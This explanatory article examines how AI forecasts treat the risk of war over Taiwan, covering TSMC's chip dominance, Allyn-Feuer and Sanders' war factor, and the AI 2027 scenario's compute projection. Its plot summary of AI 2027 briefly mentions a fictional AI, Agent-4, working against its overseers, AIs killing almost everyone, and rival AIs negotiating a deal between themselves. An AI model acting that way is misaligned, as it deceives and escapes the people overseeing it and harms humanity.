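# How AI timeline models and scenario forecasts treat the risk of war over Taiwan

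## Why a Taiwan conflict matters to AI forecasts

AI forecasters try to predict when advances in artificial intelligence will happen. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though each forecaster defines it slightly differently. Some build a timeline model, which calculates a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. Others write a scenario forecast, a plausible, detailed and dated account of one possible future. Both often rely on a compute projection, which estimates how much AI computing power ("compute") will exist, who will hold it and when. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

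Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that run advanced AI. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. For AI forecasts, a Taiwan conflict is any Chinese use of force or coercion that interrupts the island's chip exports. Such a conflict could delay AGI by reducing the supply of compute, so forecasters have to decide whether and how to account for it.

### What TSMC makes

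Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a manufacturer of chips that other companies design. Its customers include Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, though a market analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) claims that "every leading AI chip still runs through its factories". The main exceptions are Chinese, such as Huawei's AI chips, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes.

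Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, lists the three most important elements of an AI chip: the logic die, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data; and CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), an advanced packaging process that joins the two. South Korean firms supply most of the memory, while TSMC dominates logic dies and CoWoS packaging.

Several sources give a figure of about 90% for advanced logic chips, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes, the newest generations of manufacturing process. That figure includes TSMC's plants abroad. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) instead counts production on the island, and puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI requires at about 90%. In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister claimed that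 Taiwan accounts for more than 90% of the most advanced chips and a similar share of AI servers, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). He was arguing that Washington cannot do without Taiwan, and his server figure probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico and the United States. The exact percentage hardly matters to a forecaster, because at any share near 90%, losing Taiwan would mean losing nearly all of the supply.

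Taiwan's share of packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish its capacity. The trade publisher DIGITIMES forecast in mid-2025 that global capacity for this kind of packaging would be 1.3 million wafers in 2026, 28% of it "CoWoS-like". That label seems to mean other firms' equivalents, which would leave TSMC with roughly 72%. Some of those firms also package chips in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share is higher than TSMC's.

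### How much Arizona can replace

TSMC has committed $265 billion to a cluster of plants near Phoenix, Arizona. In May 2026, one of the six planned fabs (chip fabrication plants) was running, according to the Stimson Center. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which covers the company's October earnings call, reports that the second fab's walls are up, its machines are being moved in, and TSMC expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the whole plan at 12 facilities. That fits the six logic fabs and two packaging plants in TSMC's current Arizona plans, plus the four more it announced in July.

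TSMC has no firm schedule for the later plants. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an analyst in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that timing would depend on the market. He had earlier said that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona "after completion", according to Wccftech, citing Nikkei Asia. The July announcement may raise that share, but TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. If AGI arrives before about 2030, the dependence on Taiwan will therefore probably last until then.

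A blockade of Taiwan would also keep data centres from using the chips that TSMC now makes in Arizona. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 essay in a newsletter on the technology business, points out that those chips have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, laptops and ordinary processors. In principle, the tenth of advanced logic capacity outside TSMC, together with TSMC's Arizona production, could almost have met AI's demand for logic dies that year if governments or prices had diverted that capacity from other uses.

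In practice that would have been very hard. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and according to Stratechery, getting it to work on another takes years. Demand for AI chips has also grown since. By January 2026 Wei was telling investors that his customers' customers named TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck. Packaging also has no comparable pool of phone production to divert, so packaging capacity outside Taiwan is probably a better measure of the world's resilience than the number of fabs in Arizona. In late 2026 Arizona could replace very little of the finished supply.

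### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard or naval ships inspect or turn back some of the traffic to Taiwan, usually claiming to enforce Chinese law. In a blockade, China's armed forces close the island's ports and airspace. In an invasion, troops land. These affect the chip supply very differently, mainly because chips, which are light and expensive, mostly leave Taiwan by air, while fuel arrives by sea. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. Natural gas is its largest source of electricity, and its gas stocks last for weeks at best.

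A quarantine of seaports might therefore leave chip exports almost untouched for a while. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's major ports, American warships escort merchant vessels through, and both sides back down after several weeks. Fabs could keep working during that time if they had power and materials. A brief halt to flights would mostly delay the chips in production rather than destroy them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so several months of half-finished chips are in production at any moment.

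A blockade that closes the airspace stops chip exports on the first day, even if the fabs are still running. Production is then threatened as fuel runs down, because fabs need steady power around the clock and even a short outage can ruin the wafers in process. Fabs also need many imported materials and machines. The Stimson Center names lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, gallium and germanium that come almost entirely from Chinese companies, and helium. Helium supply has already been disrupted once in 2026, when the war in Iran halted production in Qatar, the source of 34% of the world's supply. A blockade need not damage the fab buildings, so production could resume once the blockade ended and fuel and materials arrived, though nobody has tried restarting leading-edge fabs on this scale.

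An invasion adds physical destruction, and who wins may not matter much to the chip supply. In Greitens and colleagues' major-war scenario, China lands troops, fights for several months, loses roughly 100,000 people and withdraws from the main island. Taiwan keeps its independence, but it could easily lose its fabs. Chinese missiles could also destroy them without a landing, according to Stratechery. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build in peacetime. Rebuilding after a war could take longer, because engineers may have died and suppliers may be unavailable.

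A forecaster who gives one probability for "a Taiwan conflict" is grouping together conflicts that could interrupt chip exports for weeks, months or years. The mildest might not interrupt exports at all.

### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

A war in the Taiwan Strait would cut the supply of new AI chips. Existing AI systems would keep running, because their chips are already in data centres, most of them far from Taiwan.

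The faster the supply of new AI chips was growing, the further a cutoff would leave the world below the stock it had expected. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will have grown 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. If production and the total stock both grow at that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 45% of all the AI chips ever made. If the supply of new chips then stopped completely, the world would have about 55% of the chips it had expected after one year, and about 30% after two.

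This arithmetic is crude. It counts wafers, but newer chips do more computing per wafer, so the shortfall in compute would be larger than the shortfall in chips. It also leaves out the roughly one-tenth of supply that comes from elsewhere, which would make the loss somewhat smaller, and the old chips that wear out, which would make it larger.

The existing stock of chips would limit the early effect of a war on AI progress. AI companies use a large part of their chips to serve customers, and in a shortage they could move some of those to training new models. A milestone that was three months away when the war began would probably arrive close to schedule, but one five years away could be delayed much longer because it depended mostly on chips that TSMC had yet to make.

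### From a supply cut to a later date

Many timeline models share a basic structure. The modeller projects how much compute AI developers will have each year and multiplies it by gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same result with less compute. The product is called effective compute. The modeller then picks a level of effective compute, often a wide range of levels, at which the AI milestone being forecast should arrive, and finds the date when the projection reaches it. This approach comes naturally to people in the field because the compute used in AI models has grown exponentially for decades, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

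In a model like this a supply cut turns into a delay almost mechanically. Let compute grow by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*. If a war freezes compute for *T* years and growth then resumes at its old rate, a milestone that lies beyond the freeze slips by

*delay = T × ln c / (ln c + ln a)*

A freeze in compute growth delays AI progress by the length of the freeze multiplied by compute's share of total progress. A one-year freeze therefore delays progress by six months if compute and algorithms contribute equally, and by the full year if all progress comes from compute.

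The formula's weak point is its assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same pace while compute stands still. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so some models make algorithmic progress depend on compute, which lengthens the delay. Companies would shorten it if they shifted chips from customers to research. The formula also leaves out the effect of a conflict on investment. Greitens and colleagues cite one estimate that a limited escalation would cost at least $2–3 trillion, and another that a Taiwan conflict would cost around $10 trillion. An economic shock of that size could sharply reduce the investment that pays for data centres, even if chips were still on sale.

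### Three ways to handle the risk

Forecasts most commonly handle the risk of war over Taiwan by assuming peace. A forecaster can do this openly by stating that the projection holds only if no war breaks out. It is also very easy to make the assumption without stating it, because past growth in compute comes from years in which no Taiwan conflict interrupted the supply, and extending that trend assumes that none will.

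A second way is to attach a war term, an explicit probability of conflict together with an effect on AI progress. In its simplest form the forecaster makes two forecasts and weights them:

*P(AGI by year Y) = (1 − w) × P(AGI by Y, given no war) + w × P(AGI by Y, given war)*

Here *w* is the probability that a war starts before year *Y* and early enough to matter. A forecaster can estimate *w* from a hazard rate, the probability that war starts in a given year if it has not started before. Evidence for the last term is scarcer. It might come from conditional questions on forecasting sites, which count only if a stated condition, such as an invasion, is met.

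The third way is to make the war an event in a story, with a date, a cause and consequences for the characters. This can show how a war and an AI race intensify each other, which a single number cannot. But a story doesn't give a probability of war, and leaving war out is weak evidence that the writer expects peace. Someone who thinks war has a 20% chance can reasonably omit it from a story about the most likely future. A probability distribution should still include it, because a distribution is supposed to cover unlikely futures too.

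A no-war forecast holds only if no Taiwan conflict occurs before the milestone, whether or not its author states this condition. An all-things-considered forecast is meant to include everything its author believes, including factors missing from the author's model. Suppose a navigation app estimates that a trip will take three hours, but the driver knows there is a one-in-ten chance that a bridge on the route is closed, which would add two hours. The app's estimate is like a no-war forecast. The driver's all-things-considered forecast has the same most likely arrival time and an average only 12 minutes later, but it also includes a one-in-ten chance of arriving two hours late.

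## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: an explicit probability that war derails AGI

Few AI forecasts estimate the risk of war. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complains that forecasters rarely say they have left such shocks out, let alone estimate them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) are an exception. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they gave AGI a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war and multiplied that into their final probability.

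Ari Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with several top finishes in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, while the contest's judges put it between about 10% and 45%.

### Ten factors and their product

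The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. In their test, the AI must do the work for $25 an hour or less, including its share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. It must also be in use at scale by 2043. An AI that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would still fail this very demanding test if it cost too much to run.

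Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then list ten conditions that must all be met, and give each a probability assuming the earlier ones are met. The last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

| Factor | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
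| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| **War does not derail progress** | **70%** | **0.47%** |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

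Most of the reduction comes from the five technical and industrial factors, which bring the estimate down to about 1% before the risk of disasters is counted. The smallest number in the table, the 16% for running costs, is based on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second, and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. Software would have to close the rest of the gap by needing far less computation than a brain does.

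### Where the 70% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that a severe war starts by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment, so the war factor is 70%. This fits the weighted formula for a war term exactly, with *w* equal to 0.4 and a war cutting the chance of AGI by the deadline to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

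For the 40%, they mostly relied on other people's forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan:

- In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave a median 14% chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. At a constant hazard rate of about 3% a year, that becomes 36% over 15 years.
- In three annual polls of international relations experts, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents predicted a military conflict in the coming year. If those shares were probabilities, the risk over 15 years would be 71%.
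- In May 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035 and a 45% chance of a blockade.

These odds are more than three years old, and even in 2023 they were for different events. A naval clash that killed 100 people might not stop chip exports for long, and a blockade could stop them without any deaths. The expert polls are the weakest of the three sources. A poll in which 7% of experts expect a war doesn't give a 7% probability of war, because the other 93% may each think it fairly likely or nearly impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted these polls because the same kind of panel had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but that is only one correct forecast.

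The extrapolation from the superforecasters has a different problem, because the paper covers about 20 years and the same hazard rate would give a 45% risk over that period, not 36%. A shorter window might still be appropriate, since a war in 2041 would have little time to delay AGI, but the 75% already allows for wars that come too late to matter.

On the other side, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite 44 years of unofficial ceasefire between China and Taiwan. Applied to that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a 31% chance of at least one conflict in the next 20 years. The rule is crude, and because the record contains no conflicts, the result depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Still, a long peace alone can't rule out a probability near the authors' estimate.

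Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered TSMC's share price, which was about 13 times the company's annual earnings in May 2023. That price gives little sign that investors expected to lose the company soon, but they point out that it could make sense even if an invasion were certain to happen 13 years later.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about 30% for a Taiwan conflict and 10% for a global war. They then raised the total to 40% because they think progress towards AGI makes war more likely. A government that sees an American company close to AGI might fear for its exports and military position, and believe it has little time to act. They call this adjustment substantial, but it adds at most ten percentage points and possibly nothing. The total before the adjustment is 30% if every global war would also involve Taiwan, and already 40% if the two kinds of war never overlap.

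### How a war would delay AGI

The 75% rests on the claim that an invasion would usually take TSMC's output away from AI developers for years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 13 ways this could happen. Taiwan's government, TSMC's own employees or the United States could sabotage the fabs, or the fighting could destroy them by accident. Skilled workers might refuse to work for the occupiers. Foreign suppliers could remotely disable the software in the fabs' machines, or stop shipping neon gas and spare parts. If China kept the fabs running, it might keep the chips. Even without a war, fear of one could discourage investment in Taiwan.

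Their most useful case is the mildest invasion they can think of, a quick and bloodless takeover that other countries answer only with a trade embargo. They argue that the fabs would stop even then. They cite Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. China could rebuild the supply chains, but that would take years, and it might not be willing or able to sell the chips abroad.

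A delay of a few years usually counts as derailment in this model because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that transformative AGI, if it arrives by 2043, will probably arrive in the last five years, leaving very little room for delay. In their version of the table for 2100, the war factor rises from 70% to 90% because there would be decades to recover. They also advise readers who expect transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. The 70% therefore depends on the 2043 deadline as well as the risk of war, so forecasters with different timelines can't simply reuse it.

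### What happens without the war factor

Dropping the war factor raises the result only from 0.40% to 0.57%, because the technical factors have already removed almost all of the probability. By comparison, dropping the running-cost factor would raise it to 2.5%. The war factor still removes 30% of whatever probability is left, so it would lower a 50% forecast to 35%.

Even large changes to the authors' assumptions about war leave the headline below 1%:

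| Chance of war | Chance that war derails AGI | War factor | AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war term | – | 1.00 | 0.57% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.46% |
| 40% (the paper) | 75% (the paper) | 0.70 | 0.40% |
| 71% (highest extrapolation) | 75% | 0.47 | 0.27% |

The 30% chance of derailment also includes wars unrelated to Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separately estimate a 7% chance that a nuclear war between great powers delays transformative AGI beyond the deadline. If none of those nuclear wars began over Taiwan, roughly 23 of the 30 points would remain for Taiwan and other conventional conflicts. Removing only those 23 points would bring the overall probability of transformative AGI by the deadline to about 0.53%.

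### Would more fabs mean less dependence on Taiwan?

In a long online discussion of the paper, one critic pointed out that the model assumes massive growth in chip production before it applies the war factor. Taiwan would probably matter much less in such a world, the critic argued, so a 30% chance of derailment would be too high. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on where chips are made today.

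Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have conceded too much to the objection that building more fabs makes Taiwan less important. That is true only if the new fabs are elsewhere, and most of TSMC's new plants are still being built in Taiwan. The objection is stronger for the late 2030s, when a worldwide building boom could have spread production out. If that cut the chance that a war would derail AGI from 75% to 40%, the war factor would rise to 0.84 and the final result to 0.48%.

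The same critic raised a problem with timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the first five factors a joint probability of about 1%, so if all five did come true before 2043, they would probably do so only just before it, leaving hardly any time for a war to derail AGI afterwards. The authors replied that the derailments come earlier. The first five factors give the chance of transformative AGI in a world without derailments, and the rest give the chance that nothing derails a world otherwise on course for it.

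That reading justifies the multiplication, but it makes it harder to argue that the arrival of AGI could provoke a war. A war in 2028 could derail AGI, but nobody would start it in response to AGI that had not yet arrived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that expensive AGI will exist for quite some time before the cheap, transformative kind. This helps their argument for wars in the 2030s, but most of the risk in their sources comes from China's long-standing aims in Taiwan rather than from AI.

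### Could Samsung and Intel take over?

Another critic thought the authors had made too much of TSMC. By this critic's estimate, Samsung was only about one generation behind in manufacturing and Intel about two, and Nvidia had been using Samsung not long before. (Nvidia did make gaming chips there, but its main data-centre chips came from TSMC.)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already assumed in the paper that production would shift to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. They replied that they thought this would still take a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity that Samsung had promised to other customers. Engineers would have to adapt the designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that put a circuit onto a wafer) and fix the early manufacturing faults. Someone would then have to build more plants, because Apple and all of TSMC's other customers would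 also be looking for a new supplier.

The critic had a good case in 2023, judging by the paper's own numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year for its AI chips. Their figures for Samsung imply about 360,000 wafers a year at the 5-nanometre generation, 18 times as many. So Samsung had plenty of physical capacity for the AI chips of the time, if it had been willing to drop other customers. The delay would have come from contracts and redesign, which might take two years rather than five.

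By 2025 AI chips needed slightly more than all the advanced logic capacity outside TSMC, so this cushion had mostly gone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected something like this. They described a 2035 in which Nvidia already fills the lines at both companies, so it has no spare capacity to turn to if it loses TSMC. Switching is harder still because packaging has even less spare capacity.

In the same exchange, the authors said that losing TSMC for a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing transformative AGI beyond 2043, which is lower than the paper's 75%. The 75% also covers nuclear wars, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but the paper attributes most of its war risk to Taiwan. Using 50% throughout would make the war factor 0.80.

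### The multiple-stage objection

The most common complaint was about the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They admit in the paper that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low number, and they discuss a famous failure. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to survive six stages, with even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds in the sixth should be better than even.

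Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their estimate mainly by saying that its probabilities are conditional. For example, they say their estimate for chip production would be far lower if they didn't already assume cheap and capable AI. They also note that the same framework gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers. The 2100 figure shows that the method can give a high answer when its inputs are high, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right or that the ten steps are the only way to reach transformative AGI.

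The objection applies to the war factor because delays can accumulate. If AGI would otherwise arrive three years before the deadline, a two-year delay from either a war or a depression would not make it miss the deadline, but both in succession would. Two separate yes-or-no factors can't represent this, and a model that added up delays in years would handle it better.

One critic proposed treating events that speed AI up the same way as derailments, and named three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. At 5% each, they would have a 14% chance of putting a lagging world back on schedule, raising the paper's 0.4% estimate to about 14%. At 1% each, the result would still be around 3%. The critic granted that rescuing a world decades behind schedule is much harder than derailing one barely on schedule.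 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and called doing so very reasonable.

A war over Taiwan could itself be one of these events, for instance if it led governments to spend heavily on AI. When a critic raised this, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked how likely it was. The critic guessed that an invasion had perhaps a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance if the war began by about 2030 and almost none if it began in 2041.

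The paper omits the possibility that a war raises the chance of AGI, which matters a great deal when the starting probability is only 0.57%. Suppose there is a 40% chance of war, and one war in five raises the chance of AGI by 2043 to 5%. Those wars alone would contribute 0.4 percentage points, as much as the paper's entire estimate, while a derailing war can subtract at most 0.57 points. The upside matters much less for a forecaster who starts at 50%, since a war could easily subtract tens of points.

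### What progress since 2023 has overtaken

Several of the paper's industrial assumptions are badly out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about $16 billion a year in early 2023 and called its growth of 50% a year blistering. At that rate, revenue would have roughly quadrupled by mid-2026. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), data centres brought in $89 billion in the quarter to July, more than 20 times the 2023 rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued in the discussion that Nvidia could not outbid Apple for scarce capacity, which is no longer a safe assumption.

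Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that a single company could raise $100 billion for a speculative AI project. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, though not all of it is for AI (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026).

The comparison with the brain has also lost force. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching one brain would take at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A critic objected in 2023 that self-driving cars managed with about a tenth of one H100's useful output, and the authors conceded that they should perhaps update. The language models that now write much of the code at AI companies also run on a tiny fraction of 100,000 H100s. The argument about robots has held up better. The authors thought transformative AGI might need 40 million new robots a year, and nobody makes general-purpose robots on anything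 like that scale.

All this makes the 0.4% look too low, but it doesn't settle whether the war factor was sound. If transformative AGI comes well before 2043, a war has less time to start and the world has more time to recover from it, so the factor should move closer to 1, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise. Whether a hazard rate of about 3% a year was reasonable depends on China and Taiwan, where the evidence has barely changed. The five years that the superforecasters were asked about ended in July 2026 without a deadly conflict, as someone who had put the risk at 14% would have expected.

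## AI 2027: Taiwan in the story and in its compute forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the risk of war a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario forecast, has Chinese leaders repeatedly discuss attacking Taiwan but does not estimate how likely an attack is. The story starts in mid-2025 and covers most of 2027 month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more readable, and Romeo Dean wrote the compute projection behind the story.

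The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads in AI, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any human. In October a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using a newer AI, Agent-4, that seems to be working against them. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. OpenBrain has superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer replacement.

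### What happens around Taiwan

Taiwan first matters in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China gets its chips by smuggling banned chips from Taiwan, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind. The General Secretary decides to nationalise AI research and send most new chips to one huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Other members of the Communist Party discuss more extreme ways to offset the West's chip advantage: "A blockade of Taiwan? A full invasion?"

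Nothing comes of this discussion. China is also behind in algorithms, so its intelligence agencies work on stealing one of OpenBrain's models instead. In reality, mid-2026 has since passed without a blockade or an invasion.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to the new site and cut that site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The island's chip exports continue uninterrupted, so this isn't the kind of Taiwan conflict that matters to a forecaster. The story then returns to OpenBrain's research.

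By August 2027 the American and Chinese governments have both realised how fast AI is improving. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute and China holds 10%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at half its pace. In Beijing, doves suggest another attempt to steal a model, while hawks urge action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify whether the hawks want a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion. China also tries without success to interest the United States in an arms control treaty, and again it does not attack Taiwan.

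China comes closest to war in the slowdown ending. By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its technical lead because it spent months replacing Agent-4. But the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him emergency powers over industry, to move most of the other American AI companies' compute to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. China's leaders fear that they will never catch up. They want both countries to slow down, and consider going to war if the United States refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway."

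Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' projects, and setting up an international regulator. Neither side wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technology for monitoring the other, so they do nothing. The United States tightens its export controls again.

In February 2028 the president asks OpenBrain's newest AI for advice. It warns him that racing ahead could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. He races ahead anyway, hoping that China won't fight and that, if it does, the two countries can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. By April OpenBrain has superintelligence and China still hasn't attacked.

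Taiwan plays no part in the race ending. China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the US president turns the offer down. Both countries then arm themselves heavily, but their AIs, which would rather not fight each other, negotiate a deal in 2029.

### Reasons for war other than AI

Almost every threat to Taiwan in the story is a response to the AI race. China's leaders consider attacking because they are short of chips or afraid of an American superintelligence. Two short remarks suggest a crisis could also have other causes.

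Taiwan appears in a footnote to the events of February 2027, when AI rises to second place on the White House's list of priorities. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that first place goes to whatever crisis is happening at the time, such as an arms buildup around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or a domestic political upheaval. They evidently think a Taiwan crisis could happen during an AI race, but they don't say that one does in the scenario.

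The other is the word "anyway" in December 2027. The natural reading is that China had been preparing to invade for its own long-standing reasons, and that AI gave it one more. However, Party members had been talking about Taiwan as a way to cut off America's chips since mid-2026. The preparations could have begun with those discussions, but they don't lead to an invasion in the story.

The story describes how AI might provoke a war but contains very little about China's older aims in Taiwan, which account for most of the risk in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's sources.

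### How the compute forecast works

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the world's AI compute through 2027. Dean counts chips that are at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. He expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

That growth rate is the product of two yearly increases. Chips become about 1.35 times as efficient, and factories make about 1.65 times as many, measured by silicon area. This gives 2.23, which Dean rounds up.

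| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| New compute (H100-equivalents) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Dean takes the efficiency figure from a historical trend published by Epoch AI and checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects Nvidia's Rubin chip, which he thinks will be in wide use by 2027, to do six times as much arithmetic as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times as much arithmetic per unit of silicon area in three years, which matches the trend.

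Dean considers whether wafers, packaging or high-bandwidth memory will limit production first, and rules out wafers. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023, so even if their output doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% by 2027. This estimate has held up well so far. Two doublings from 3% give 12% in 2025, which is about the share of the world's advanced logic dies that Epoch AI found AI chips used that year. Dean expects wafers to become the limit only after 2027, slowing production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

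Packaging and memory are the tighter limits. TSMC planned to expand its advanced packaging capacity about 1.6-fold a year but had recently achieved 2.5-fold, so Dean assumes it will beat its plan and double capacity each year. He then divides by 1.2, because newer packages are harder to make and more of them fail, which gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year. He makes the same adjustment for memory, where the South Korean firm SK Hynix also planned 1.6-fold growth.

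Dean concentrates on TSMC and SK Hynix because they have about 90% and 60% of their markets, and he expects the other producers to follow similar trends. TSMC's dominance makes forecasting easier because one company's plans cover nearly the whole supply, but it also means that one event could stop nearly all of it. Dean adjusts for demand, manufacturing difficulty and limits on expansion, all of which affect how fast production grows, but his text does not allow for production to fall.

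Dean considers how governments might affect who gets the chips, but not what they might do to the factories that make them. He expects the United States to enforce its export controls poorly and China to smuggle in large quantities of chips, which leaves China with roughly 13% of the world's compute in 2027, about the same share as in 2024.

### What a cutoff would do to the forecast

Dean expects there to be 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 60 million of them made that year. The following table shows how many there would be if a conflict started at each of the three points when Taiwan comes up in the main story. It assumes that the conflict immediately cuts new supply by 90% and lasts until the end of 2027, which would take an invasion or a long blockade.

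| Start of the conflict | Stock at that point | Stock at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | about 28M | about 35M | 65% |
| February 2027 | about 43M | about 50M | 50% |
| August 2027 | about 69M | about 70M | 30% |
| No conflict (Dean) | – | 100M | – |

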